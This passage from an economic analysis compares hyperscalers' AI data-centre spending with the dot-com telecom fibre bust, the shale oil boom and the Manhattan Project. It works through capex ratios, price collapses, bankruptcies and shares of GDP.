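| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand works out to four times its starting level, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of its actual growth. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

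Traffic also did not bring in revenue in proportion to its volume. Coffman and Odlyzko put internet revenue in America at under $25 billion in 2000, when the whole telephone industry took in around $300 billion. Mobile phones generated only about 1,500 terabytes of traffic a month, a small fraction of what the internet backbones carried, but brought in $49 billion from customers. A carrier could therefore have forecast its traffic correctly and still missed its revenue forecast.

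A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, contrasts WorldCom's talk of traffic growing tenfold each year with the plans of Global Crossing, an undersea cable company, which assumed that traffic would double annually. Global Crossing's forecast was about right, but the company wrongly expected competitors to struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Encouraged by WorldCom's forecast, many competitors obtained them, and their cables helped to ruin Global Crossing. An AI company that forecasts demand well faces the same danger, because its prices depend partly on what its rivals build.

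### More data through each fibre

While carriers were overestimating demand, engineers were greatly increasing the amount of data each fibre could carry. Before 1996, a glass fibre carried a single beam of light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many beams of different colours through the same fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. A leading system in 1996 could send eight colours and 20 gigabits per second, according to Doms. By 2000 the best systems could send 160 colours and 400 gigabits per second, a twentyfold increase in both.

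Odlyzko estimates that better equipment raised the capacity of each strand of fibre about a hundredfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Carriers also installed enough fibre to multiply the total length of strands by five. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. Even with Doms's estimate of a twentyfold improvement in equipment, potential capacity would still have grown a hundredfold.

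Multiplexing also weakened the case for digging new routes. A carrier that ran short of capacity could add new equipment to the ends of its existing fibre for much less than the cost of a trench, and so could its competitors. More efficient AI software similarly lets a company do more work with the servers it already owns. But software cannot make an old chip match a new one, so the owner of a data centre benefits less from new technology than the owner of a buried cable did.

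### Unused fibre and falling prices

The research firm TeleGeography estimated that by early 2003 only about 10% of America's long-distance fibres carried any traffic, and that those fibres used about 10% of their available channels, according to Laser Focus World. Together, these estimates imply that about 1% of potential capacity was in use. The routes into Chicago could in theory have carried 1,800 terabits per second, but carriers had equipped only 1.3% of that capacity. Odlyzko estimated that average US internet traffic would have fitted into less than half of one modern fibre if it had all been going to the same place.

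These figures overstate the waste. As Doms explained, unused or "dark" fibre is cheap, so it made sense to bury cables with as many as 432 strands and fit the expensive equipment later, a few channels at a time. Some spare capacity is also normal. In *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, Odlyzko (2003) found that internet backbones usually run at 10% to 15% of capacity, because traffic comes in bursts and carriers have to add capacity in large steps. Odlyzko (2002) also wrote, in the slide deck *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, that there was less excess equipment than excess fibre, since much of the equipment soon became obsolete.

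The surplus was also limited to long-haul and undersea cables, which accounted for less than a quarter of the fibre installed in the United States by the end of 2001. Laser Focus World judged that the bottleneck was in the "access network", the local connections to homes and offices. This bottleneck slowed the growth of long-haul traffic, because someone with a slow modem can't send much data across the country, however good the cable is.

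Falling prices are better evidence of overbuilding than dark fibre. Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* reported in 2002 that prices for capacity between major cities in America and Europe had fallen by about 70% a year for three years. The annual price of a 155-megabit circuit between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to less than $150,000 at the start of 2002. Prices could fall this far because carriers had already paid most of their costs when they laid the fibre. A carrier short of cash was then better off accepting any price above its running costs than leaving the fibre unused.

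Growing traffic could not make up for falling prices. If a carrier sells twice as much capacity as the year before at prices 70% lower, its revenue falls by 40%. To avoid losing revenue, it would need prices to fall by no more than half.

Prices kept falling after Lightwave's *Bankrupt carriers avoiding price wars, according to TeleGeography research* (April 2003) reported that construction had stopped and prices were at last stabilising. Wired later reported that prices had fallen a further 49% between European cities and 55% between American ones in a single year, although internet traffic had more than doubled worldwide. By then revenue from each route was roughly flat, which was an improvement, but it was still far below what the builders had counted on.

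### Bankruptcies

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July. It listed more than $100 billion of assets, which made its bankruptcy the largest in American history at the time.

A month earlier, WorldCom had admitted to recording $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capex, mostly fees for using other companies' lines. Recorded as capex, a $100 fee reduces profit by $20 a year, like the $100 server, instead of by $100 at once. The entries also inflated WorldCom's capital intensity. Odlyzko suggests in his lecture that creative accounting like this delayed the industry's collapse by about a year, since insiders could already see in 2001 that the demand was missing.

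Telecom shares lost about $4 trillion of value worldwide, according to Noam, and capital investment fell by half. The fall in investment hurt suppliers most. Doms estimates that telecom companies cut their spending on information technology by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the drop in such spending across the American economy.

Odlyzko pointed out that the telecom industry's total revenue was still rising after the crash. Mobile companies were booming and the Baby Bells were stable, while the long-distance carriers lost revenue, mostly on voice calls. The losses from the crash fell on the people who had financed new long-haul and local networks and on the manufacturers who had equipped them.

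### Was the telecom industry's capital intensity lower than today's?

Claims that the hyperscalers have passed the telecom bubble usually rest on Morgan Stanley's estimate that telecom capex peaked at 32% of sales. Other figures from the period give a higher ratio. Doms puts capex in 2000 at $121 billion, about 40% of the $300 billion that Coffman and Odlyzko give as the industry's revenue. This ratio is rough, because Doms's total includes some spending abroad and the revenue figure covers only the United States. Government counts of capex were usually about 10% lower, which would bring the ratio down to 36%. Morgan Stanley's ratio may be lower because the bank counted a wider group of companies, with more revenue.

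The five hyperscalers' 41% for 2026 is therefore one to nine percentage points above the telecom peak. Morgan Stanley's own June forecast for the five, which left out finance leases, was 36%, no higher than the lower of the two new estimates. So it is safer to say that the hyperscalers' figure is about as high as in the dot-com bubble than to say it is higher.

The telecom average also combines old telephone companies with new entrants, and their annual reports for 2000 show how far apart they were.

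| 2000 | Capex, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 17.6 | 64.7 | 27% |
| SBC | 13.1 | 51.5 | 25% |
| Level 3 | 5.6 | 1.2 | about 470% |

Verizon and SBC were the two largest Baby Bells, while Level 3 was building a national network almost from nothing. Level 3's capex was almost five times its revenue, which was small and came partly from older businesses such as coal mining.

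The hyperscalers are spending heavily compared with the Baby Bells. Amazon's 2026 ratio of 27% matches Verizon's, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are at 40% to 55% and Oracle is at 115%. The claim that today's ratio is higher than in the dot-com bubble therefore holds comfortably for large, profitable companies. But all five are far below Level 3, and companies like Level 3 did the worst of the overbuilding. Smaller AI cloud providers may resemble Level 3 more closely.

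The telecom average included revenue that didn't belong to the firms that needed it. A Baby Bell's income from telephone calls lowered the industry's ratio but didn't help pay Level 3's bondholders. At the hyperscalers, the company that earns the advertising or software revenue is usually the one that builds the data centres. That revenue doesn't make a bad investment any better, but it lets the company absorb losses that would have bankrupted a new carrier.

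### Who bought the fibre, and how long it took to fill

The new owners paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost. Caslon, an Australian research firm, cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers between 2000 and 2004 for about $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing out of bankruptcy for $250 million.

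Level 3 survived even though its forecast was wrong. It received $500 million from Warren Buffett and other investors in 2002, then spent a decade buying its former rivals' networks, including Global Crossing in 2011. The Lincoln Daily News put its market value at $10.5 billion in 2014, up from about $1 billion in 2001. Internet companies also wanted cheap capacity, and in January 2005 Google was advertising for someone to negotiate dark fibre contracts.

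Nobody can say exactly when demand caught up. Coffman and Odlyzko suggested in 2001 that supply and demand might be roughly in balance within a few years. By TeleGeography's figures, it would have taken longer. If 1% of potential capacity was in use in early 2003 and use doubled every year, filling the rest would have taken almost seven years, until late 2009. At the 85% growth that one analyst measured for 2002, it would have taken seven and a half. These estimates are rough because better equipment kept adding capacity, and some of the old fibre probably never carried anything, since carriers had often buried spare ducts and could pull newer fibre through those instead. Even in 2014, when business had recovered enough to set off a round of acquisitions, the fastest growth was in local routes to buildings rather than the long-haul cables left over from the boom.

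Waiting seven years for demand is expensive even if the demand does come. An investor who wants 10% a year needs $195 back after seven years for every $100 invested. Most of the original investors couldn't wait that long because their companies ran out of money.

### Did the public gain from the bust?

The bust arguably had benefits, because the fibre stayed in the ground after its builders went bankrupt. The next owners had paid so little for it that they could charge low prices and still make money, and internet companies could build services that would have been too expensive at the prices charged in 2000. People outside America also benefited. The OECD economist Sam Paltridge, quoted by Caslon, said that Wall Street had "inadvertently financed more telecom infrastructure overseas than the World Bank".

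American output per hour grew by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2003, compared with 1.4% in the two decades before. Doms takes this as a sign that businesses on the whole had not wasted their money on information technology. But most of that technology was computers and software, and Doms considers telecoms one of the areas where companies clearly did overspend.

In the 2008 lecture, Odlyzko counts the dot-com companies as a success for society, because Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost. He is harsher about the fibre, calling about $100 billion of the money that went into American long-haul networks "a waste", apart from some indirect benefits in shaking up the industry.

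Some of the money that bondholders and other investors lost went to other people. When a company sells a $30 billion network for $4 billion, the network still works, and the $26 billion difference goes partly to the buyers and partly to their customers as lower prices. But the labour and materials in a cable that nobody ever used were a loss to everyone.

The overbuilding also hurt the public. Noam writes that equipment manufacturing collapsed and telecom research "withered". McCarthy concludes that overoptimistic investment, especially in telecoms, probably contributed to the 2001 recession. Homes and offices still lacked fast local connections, and some of the money spent on a tenth national network would have done more good if spent on those connections.

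## Why did the shale oil boom lose money while output grew?

American companies produced about 5.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2010 and 12.3 million in 2019, and they sold practically all of it. Unlike the telecom carriers, which had built for traffic that didn't exist, the companies that drilled for shale oil had customers. They still spent some $300 billion more over the decade than their operations brought in, and about 200 of them went bankrupt.

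### How companies get oil out of shale

In an ordinary oil field, oil flows through porous rock to a vertical well. Shale and similar "tight" rocks also contain oil, but their pores are so small and poorly connected that hardly any of it moves. Engineers solved this problem by combining two older techniques.

In horizontal drilling, a crew drills down for a mile or two, then turns the drill bit sideways and follows the oil-bearing layer for another mile or more. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, the crew then pumps water, sand and chemicals into the well at high pressure to crack the surrounding rock. The sand holds the cracks open, and oil flows through them into the well.

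A fracked well drains only the rock close to its cracks, so it produces most of its oil early. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) that if all investment stopped, production of tight oil and shale gas would fall by more than 35% within a year and by a further 15% the year after, while world oil output would fall by about 8% a year. At that rate, a shale company that pumps 100,000 barrels a day needs new wells producing more than 35,000 barrels a day within a year to keep its output level.

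In 2025, more than nine-tenths of the oil from new onshore wells in the lower 48 US states replaced lost output from older wells. *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that wells drilled that year supplied 2.9 million barrels a day, while total onshore output in those states grew by only about 240,000 barrels a day.

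Shale companies' accounts are easy to misread because operating cash flow excludes the cost of drilling, which counts as capex. A company can therefore report healthy operating cash flow in a year when it drills too little to maintain its output. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, wrote that many indebted producers never generated enough cash to drill the wells they needed to sustain production, let alone reward investors.

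### Output doubled, but the price did not hold

Shale accounts for most of the output growth in the table below, which uses EIA annual averages. The price is for West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark. The last row is output multiplied by price, which is only a rough guide to what producers received.

| | 2010 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, million barrels a day | 5.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
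| Price, $ a barrel | 79 | 93 | 43 | 57 | 39 | 95 | 65 |
| Value of the year's output, $ billion | 160 | 300 | 140 | 260 | 160 | 420 | 320 |

Companies produced 40% more oil in 2019 than in 2014, but the total output was worth about one-seventh less. Texas led the growth. Its output more than quadrupled between 2010 and 2019, according to Enerdata's *US crude oil production grew by 11% in 2019*.

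In the first years of the boom, oil cost around $100 a barrel and companies borrowed heavily to drill more. The EIA's *U.S. oil companies closer to balancing capital investment with operating cash flow* (2016) covers 39 listed producers that operated only onshore in the United States. In 2012 and early 2013, their operating cash flow paid for about half of their capital spending on wells and equipment, and they had to raise the rest by borrowing, issuing shares or selling assets.

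The borrowing did not look reckless at the time. In July 2014, just as the oil price began to fall, the EIA observed in *As cash flow flattens, major energy companies increase debt, sell assets* that interest rates were low, that smaller producers typically borrow to grow, and that lenders expected the extra oil to pay for the extra debt.

By then American output had risen by more than three million barrels a day in four years, or roughly 3.5% of world consumption. An increase that large could push the price down sharply, because people don't use much more oil right away when it gets cheaper. In late 2014 OPEC, the Saudi-led cartel of oil-exporting countries, chose to defend its market share instead of cutting output to support the price. Brent, the global benchmark, fell from above $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to an average of about $34 in the first quarter of 2016.

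### Why a lower price hurt so much

Suppose that a well costs $100 to drill and yields two barrels over its life, and that pumping and transporting each barrel costs $25. (Real wells cost millions of dollars and yield hundreds of thousands of barrels.)

| | Oil at $100 | Oil at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $200 | $100 |
| Running costs | $50 | $50 |
| Cash from the well | $150 | $50 |
| Cost of drilling | $100 | $100 |
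| Profit or loss | $50 | –$50 |

When the price halves, the cash from the well falls by two-thirds, even though the owner sells as much oil as before. The owner has no reason to stop pumping, because each barrel still brings in $25 more than it costs to produce. Low prices therefore discourage new wells but do little to reduce the flow from existing ones. Telecom carriers were in the same position once they had buried their fibre.

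Debt made things worse. In the year to June 2015, onshore producers' debt repayments equaled 83% of their operating cash flow, according to the EIA's *Debt service uses a rising share* (2015). Borrowing more had become expensive, since investors demanded interest rates 11 percentage points above the risk-free rate on the riskier energy companies' bonds. Many producers also had bank credit lines whose limits depended on the value of the oil they had yet to pump. Banks reassessed these limits twice a year, so a lower oil price reduced both a company's cash flow and its ability to borrow.

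Some evidence suggests that debt also distorted drilling. *Drilling and Debt* (2020), by Erik Gilje, Elena Loutskina and Daniel Murphy, studied 69 oil and gas firms and found that heavily indebted ones completed wells early, even though this reduced the wells' long-run returns, especially when the firms were about to renegotiate their loans. The likely reason is that a producing well is better collateral than an undrilled one.

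Companies eventually cut back. In early 2016 the 39 onshore producers had their lowest quarterly operating cash flow in five years, but they had reduced capex even faster and so came closer to funding it from that cash flow. Their output fell year on year for the first time in those five years.

### Bankruptcies and write-downs

The law firm Haynes Boone (2022) counted bankruptcies among North American oil and gas producers from 2015 to 2021. An average of 39 producers filed each year, or about 270 in total. The worst year was 2016, when 70 producers with $56.8 billion of debt filed. The firm's widely quoted total of $321 billion of debt also includes pipeline operators and drilling services companies, so it overstates what the producers alone owed.

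Bankruptcy didn't take much oil off the market. Creditors who take over a well want it to keep producing, and output was growing again by 2017. It rose 17% in 2018 and 11% in 2019, according to the EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 11% in 2019*. Prices had partly recovered and costs had fallen. In 2018 the profit margins of listed American oil companies passed their peak from before the 2014 crash. But JPT's *Shale Oil Focus Shifts to Cash Flow, Squeezing Growth and Small Players* reported in 2019 that smaller producers were finding it harder to raise money. Haynes Boone (2020) counted 42 producer bankruptcies in 2019, before the pandemic.

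During the pandemic, the American oil price fell below zero for a day in April 2020. That June, the consulting firm Deloitte (2020) estimated in *The Great Compression* that about 30% of shale operators were technically insolvent with oil at $35 a barrel, and half at $20. Deloitte also wrote that the boom had "peaked without making money for the industry in aggregate", as quoted by Industrial Info Resources. Since 2010 the industry had accumulated $300 billion of negative free cash flow, written down more than $450 billion of invested capital and gone through more than 190 bankruptcies.

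Adding these figures together would count some losses twice. Free cash flow falls when a company spends money to drill a well. A write-down comes later, when the company acknowledges that the well is worth less than the value recorded in its accounts.

The $300 billion of negative free cash flow doesn't prove a loss on its own either, because a company that is growing fast and investing well can have it too. The write-downs are stronger evidence, since companies don't have to write down investments that are paying off. But they also depend on the oil price at the time, and Deloitte published its study when the price was near its low. Deloitte warned that up to $300 billion of further write-downs might follow. By the time of its *2021 oil and gas industry outlook*, shale companies had written down about $145 billion since the start of 2020, roughly half that amount.

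Onshore producers were already spending twice their operating cash flow when oil was close to $100, so the price collapse can't fully explain the losses. They were betting that the price would stay high long enough to repay the money, and many had left themselves no margin for error if it fell.

### Spending discipline after 2020

After the second crash, investors wanted dividends and share buybacks more than growth, and companies began to put those payouts first. The change showed most clearly in 2022, when oil averaged about $95 a barrel, two-thirds more than in 2019, yet American output remained slightly lower than in 2019. Output passed the 2019 level only in 2023, according to the annual totals in the EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. Shortages of workers and equipment probably held drillers back too, but ten years earlier a similar price had set off a rush to drill.

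Output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, even though companies ran 5% fewer rigs and drilled 1% fewer wells in the lower 48 states than the year before. The consulting firm EY (2026) also says the industry is producing more while choosing its investments more carefully.

The war with Iran has tested this restraint in 2026. In August, *U.S. shale majors cut spending despite higher oil prices* (Nguyen, 2026) reported cuts at the big shale companies. In November, *Big Oil Pockets Near-Record Profits but Spending Restraint Signals Long-Term Doubts* (Offshore Engineer, 2026) reported that Western producers were reluctant to expand despite the windfall. One chief executive in the Permian Basin, the largest American shale region, equated drilling as much as possible with "economic suicide", according to *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers* (McDonnell, 2026).

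Shareholders are now doing well. ConocoPhillips earned $4 billion in the third quarter (Marketplace, *U.S. oil companies post billions in Q3 profits*, 2026), and the shale specialist EOG Resources (2026) raised its regular dividend by 8%. So the technology had value, but people who invested after 2020 got a much better deal than those who paid for the boom.

### Jeff Currie's comparison with AI

Jeff Currie, a commodities analyst at the investment firm Carlyle, compared AI spending with shale in a November 2025 research note, summarised in *AI spending boom mirrors early shale-era 'growth at all costs'* (Wethe, 2025). Currie wrote that capex across the energy industry peaked at 110% to 120% of cash flow, and that technology spending at such levels "should raise a lot of questions". The crash that followed the energy industry's peak wiped out $2.6 trillion of shareholders' wealth.

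The EIA's 2014 figures are roughly consistent with this. In the year to March 2014, 127 oil and gas companies around the world generated $568 billion in cash from operations, and their major uses of cash totaled $677 billion, or 119% of that amount. Those uses included share buybacks, so capex alone took a smaller share. Currie may have used a different group of companies.

American shale producers were also more exposed than an industry-wide figure suggests. Capex was about 200% of operating cash flow for the 39 onshore producers in the EIA's data. The four largest hyperscalers' combined capex was still below 100% of their operating cash flow over the year to September 2026.

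Currie's more original point, quoted in Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025), is that big technology companies now produce "a physical commodity with a supply and demand balance just like an energy company". Data centres produce computing time, which customers can rent by the hour, much as they buy oil by the barrel. If suppliers add capacity faster than demand grows, the hourly price has to fall until customers rent all of it.

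Currie thinks the industry is too confident that the price of renting a chip will settle at around $1 to $2 an hour, just as shale producers were too confident of $100 oil. A chip rented out all year brings in $17,520 at $2 an hour and $8,760 at $1, so the owner's revenue could halve even if the price stays within that range. That is proportionally as large a fall as oil dropping from $100 to $50.

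Currie also sees a resemblance in the financing. Early in the boom, shale producers kept only their drilling debt on their own balance sheets. Special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own and finance a particular project, borrowed the money for pipelines, and the producers signed long-term contracts with them. Some data centre deals now work the same way. Such contracts can commit a company to years of payments that its capex figures don't show. In both booms, companies also hurried to secure good sites before their rivals did.

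In Currie's version of the bust, cheap Chinese AI technology and low-cost foreign providers have the role Saudi Arabia had in oil. I think this is the weakest part of the analogy, because Saudi Arabia could add or withhold a large amount of an identical product almost at will, and no supplier of computing can do that.

### Is Big Tech's capital intensity really higher than the oil industry's?

The Economist's column says the hyperscalers' capital spending, at 40% of revenue, is a larger share than the oil industry spent in the shale boom. Whether this is true depends on which oil companies the comparison includes. The table uses cash capex from annual reports for 2013, when oil was still expensive.

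| 2013 | Capex, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 33.7 | 421 | 8% |
| Chevron | 38.0 | 220 | 17% |
| EOG Resources | 7.1 | 14.5 | 49% |
| Continental Resources | about 3.7 | about 3.5 | over 100% |

The claim is true by a wide margin for ExxonMobil and Chevron, which are integrated companies that refine and sell oil as well as produce it, but false for EOG and Continental, which were shale specialists.

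The EIA's sample suggests that EOG and Continental were not unusual. Companies in the sample typically spent about twice their operating cash flow on capex. At that ratio, a company's capital intensity is below 41% only if it keeps less than about 21 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating cash. Shale producers kept much more than that when oil was near $100, and EOG kept about half. A producer with EOG's margin and the sample's typical spending would have had a capital intensity of about 100%.

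Integrated oil companies have low ratios of capex to revenue partly because they buy other producers' crude, refine it and sell it. This adds a lot of revenue and needs relatively little capex, much like Amazon's retail business. ExxonMobil's revenue was also large enough to dominate the combined ratio, so the four companies in the table together spent only about one-eighth of their revenue on capex, even though one of them spent more than its entire revenue.

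Comparisons are fairest between similar kinds of business. Amazon as a whole, at 27% for 2026, is well above ExxonMobil or Chevron. Amazon's cloud division, at 110% in the first quarter, and Oracle, at 115% for its current fiscal year, look more like Continental. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, at 40% to 55%, are close to EOG, which survived the bust.

The oil price also affects capital intensity, the ratio of capex to revenue. Chevron cut its capex by more than a fifth between 2013 and 2015, but its capital intensity rose from 17% to 23% because its revenue fell faster. An oil company's capital intensity can therefore be highest after the boom has ended.

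### Losing money on a product that everyone wants

Shale is a clear case of overbuilding without idle capacity. The wells produced oil and refineries bought it, but many wells could not earn back their cost at the lower prices that followed.

No single company could have prevented this. The 39 onshore producers in the EIA's data pumped an average of about 54,000 barrels a day each in early 2016, less than 0.1% of world supply. If one of them had stopped drilling, it would have lost sales without raising the price, even though the companies' combined output did affect the market.

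Better technology didn't protect shale companies either. A company that drills more cheaply earns more at a given oil price, but when its rivals learn the same methods, they all drill more and the price drops towards the new, lower cost. In 2025 oil executives put the break-even price of new wells in the two main parts of the Permian at $61 and $62 a barrel, while the market price averaged $65.

Henry Gladwyn of the investment firm OMERS Ventures, whom Axios also quotes, argues that shale "succeeded so completely that it reshaped the global energy order" while many of its investors were ruined. He expects AI to follow the same path.

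But computing differs from oil in ways that could soften a fall in price. Oil has a world price because one barrel is a close substitute for another of the same grade. Cloud companies sell computing together with software, storage and support, and switching providers takes time and money. Meta runs its servers mainly for its own apps, so it does not depend directly on a rental price. Companies that rent out bare chips by the hour are much closer to what Currie describes.

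Drivers don't drive twice as far when fuel costs half as much, so even a small surplus of oil can cause a large fall in price. But customers may use far more computing if it gets cheaper. This would help the hyperscalers only if use grew fast enough to make up for the lower price, which did not happen in telecoms.

The hyperscalers are also few and large. If Microsoft or Amazon built less, the supply of computing would be noticeably smaller, so each has more reason for restraint than a shale driller had. Currie acknowledges this difference, noting that nobody talked about monopoly in shale as people do about AI. So far, though, fear of losing customers to one another seems to be the stronger motive, since three of the four raised the lower end of their 2026 capex guidance between April and October.

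Most hyperscalers have other profitable businesses to absorb losses on data centres, just as ExxonMobil had refineries. Shale specialists had little except oil to sell, so a fall in the oil price reduced nearly all of their income.

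## How does the spending compare with the Manhattan Project and with GDP?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is 60 to 70 times that amount, so Weise's "more than three times" must be adjusted for inflation. Whether the claim is right depends on which costs are included and which price index is used to convert them.

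### What the atomic bomb cost

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report (Stine 2009), puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which also breaks down the total, gives $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Both figures come from the same official history, so the extra year probably explains the difference.

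| Cost to the end of 1945 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

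More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the nuclear fuel. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4%. The project was mostly heavy industry, so it resembles a data centre boom more than its reputation suggests.

The comparison understates what the hyperscalers spend. Brookings' total includes the cost of running the plants as well as building them, but the hyperscalers' capex leaves out running costs such as electricity and salaries.

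### Adjusting for inflation

The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* lists the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the prices households pay, at 17.6 for 1944, the year the project spent the most. The monthly figures in the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) average 327.4 for January to March 2026. Consumer prices therefore rose about 18.6-fold, which makes $1.89 billion equivalent to about $35 billion in early 2026 dollars.

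The GDP deflator covers the prices of everything a country produces, including machinery, buildings and weapons, so it is arguably the better index for a project that bought factories rather than consumer goods. Its increase equals the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a country's annual output, divided by the growth of that output with price changes removed. According to official figures republished by DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions (GDPSOPQ027S)*, GDP in current dollars grew about 139-fold between 1944 and the third quarter of 2025. Output grew about 9.5-fold, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* and its quarterly counterpart. Prices therefore rose about 14.6-fold, or roughly 14.8-fold by early 2026.

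| Cost in 1940s dollars | Converted with | Cost in early 2026 dollars | First-quarter capex as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.89 billion | CPI | $35 billion | 3.7 |
| $1.89 billion | GDP deflator | $28 billion | 4.7 |
| $2.2 billion | CPI | $41 billion | 3.2 |
| $2.2 billion | GDP deflator | $33 billion | 4.0 |

"More than three times" is correct in all four cases, though rather low in three of them. Other journalists have used similar numbers. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) put the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost at roughly $36 billion, which would make the multiple 3.6.

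One plausible method gives a lower ratio. Brookings converted its total to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and updating that figure with the CPI gives $45 billion. The first quarter's capex would be 2.9 times as much. The Brookings conversion implies that prices rose 11.4-fold from 1944 to 1996, but the CPI rose only 8.9-fold, so Brookings must have used another index, perhaps one for military costs.

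The claim is also weaker if it covers only AI. If AI takes about 75% of hyperscaler capex, as CreditSights estimated, the four companies spent about $98 billion on AI in the quarter. That is 2.4 to 2.8 times the Manhattan Project's cost when adjusting for inflation with the CPI, and 3.0 to 3.5 times with the deflator.

### Adjusting for the size of the economy

Adjusting for inflation shows what the bomb would cost at today's prices, but it doesn't measure the burden on the economy. America produces almost ten times as much as it did in 1944, so $35 billion is a much smaller burden now than $1.89 billion was then.

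American GDP was $224 billion in 1944. The Manhattan Project's whole cost equaled 0.84% of that by Brookings' total and 0.98% by Stine's. GDP has averaged about $32.5 trillion a year so far in 2026, based on the first three quarters in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The same shares of 2026 GDP would be $274 billion and $319 billion.

On this basis, the four companies' first-quarter spending was less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project. Their capex for the whole of 2026, about $730 billion, would be 2.3 to 2.7 times the project's cost.

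This still compares three months of spending with several years' worth. Stine found that the project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which would be about $130 billion today. The four companies spent that much in one quarter, so relative to the economy, they were spending about four times as fast as the project did at its peak.

| First-quarter capex compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|
| The project's whole cost, adjusted for inflation | 3.2 to 4.7 |
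| The project's whole cost, as a share of GDP | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Three months at the project's peak rate, as a share of GDP | about 4 |

How the Apollo moon programme compares with the Manhattan Project depends on the measure. Apollo cost more than four times as much in constant dollars, but by Stine's figures spending on both peaked at 0.4% of GDP. The economy had grown in between, and NASA spread the cost over 14 years.

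### Why a weapons programme is a poor guide

The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer, and it wanted a bomb before Germany had one. It did not sell the bombs, so the plants earned no revenue, and the usual test for overbuilding, comparing revenue with cost, does not apply.

Duplication could be sensible even when it was wasteful, because nobody knew which way of making nuclear fuel would work. The Army therefore paid for both uranium and plutonium. Oak Ridge alone had three uranium plants using different methods, and the two largest cost about $500 million each. A company that built three factories to make one product would probably lose money on at least two of them, but for the Army, finishing late would have been far worse than paying for a plant it turned out not to need.

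Secrecy also removed the usual checks on spending. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly one-fifteenth of the eventual cost. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. The hyperscalers, by contrast, have to explain their plans every quarter to investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike the answers.

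Stine asked whether the bomb and the moon landing were good models for government energy research, and saw the same problem. Unlike the bomb, a new energy technology would have to sell to private buyers to succeed. Data centres also depend on buyers.

Other wartime comparisons are easy to find and just as accurate. America spent $64 billion on tanks in the Second World War, in Brookings' 1996 dollars, or about $134 billion when updated with the CPI. The four companies spent about that much in one quarter. This comparison is no more useful than the Manhattan Project one for judging whether they are building too many data centres. The data centres would earn the same even if the bomb had cost ten times as much and made Big Tech's spending look modest.

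### Shares of GDP

Commercial booms make better comparisons, and economists usually compare them by their share of GDP. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put hyperscaler capex at 0.3% of GDP in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025. Analysts' forecasts imply about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% in 2000 and housing investment at 6.6% in 2005.

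Slok's telecom figure is consistent with the $121 billion of capex that Doms reported for 2000, which was also about 1.2% of that year's GDP of roughly $10 trillion.

The year 2026 falls between Slok's figures. The four companies' October guidance is about 2.2% of GDP, or 2.6% with Oracle included. Forecasts have risen quickly since February, when Slok estimated that the five companies would spend $646 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP, as Silicon Canals reported.

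As with the Manhattan Project, AI spending looks bigger next to the telecom boom in inflation-adjusted dollars than as a share of GDP. Quartz put the telecom peak at roughly $200 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, and noted that four companies planned to spend more than three times that in 2026. As a share of GDP, their spending is a little less than twice the telecom peak. Both calculations are right, but the economy has grown a lot since 2000 and can support a larger investment than it could then.

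### Railroads

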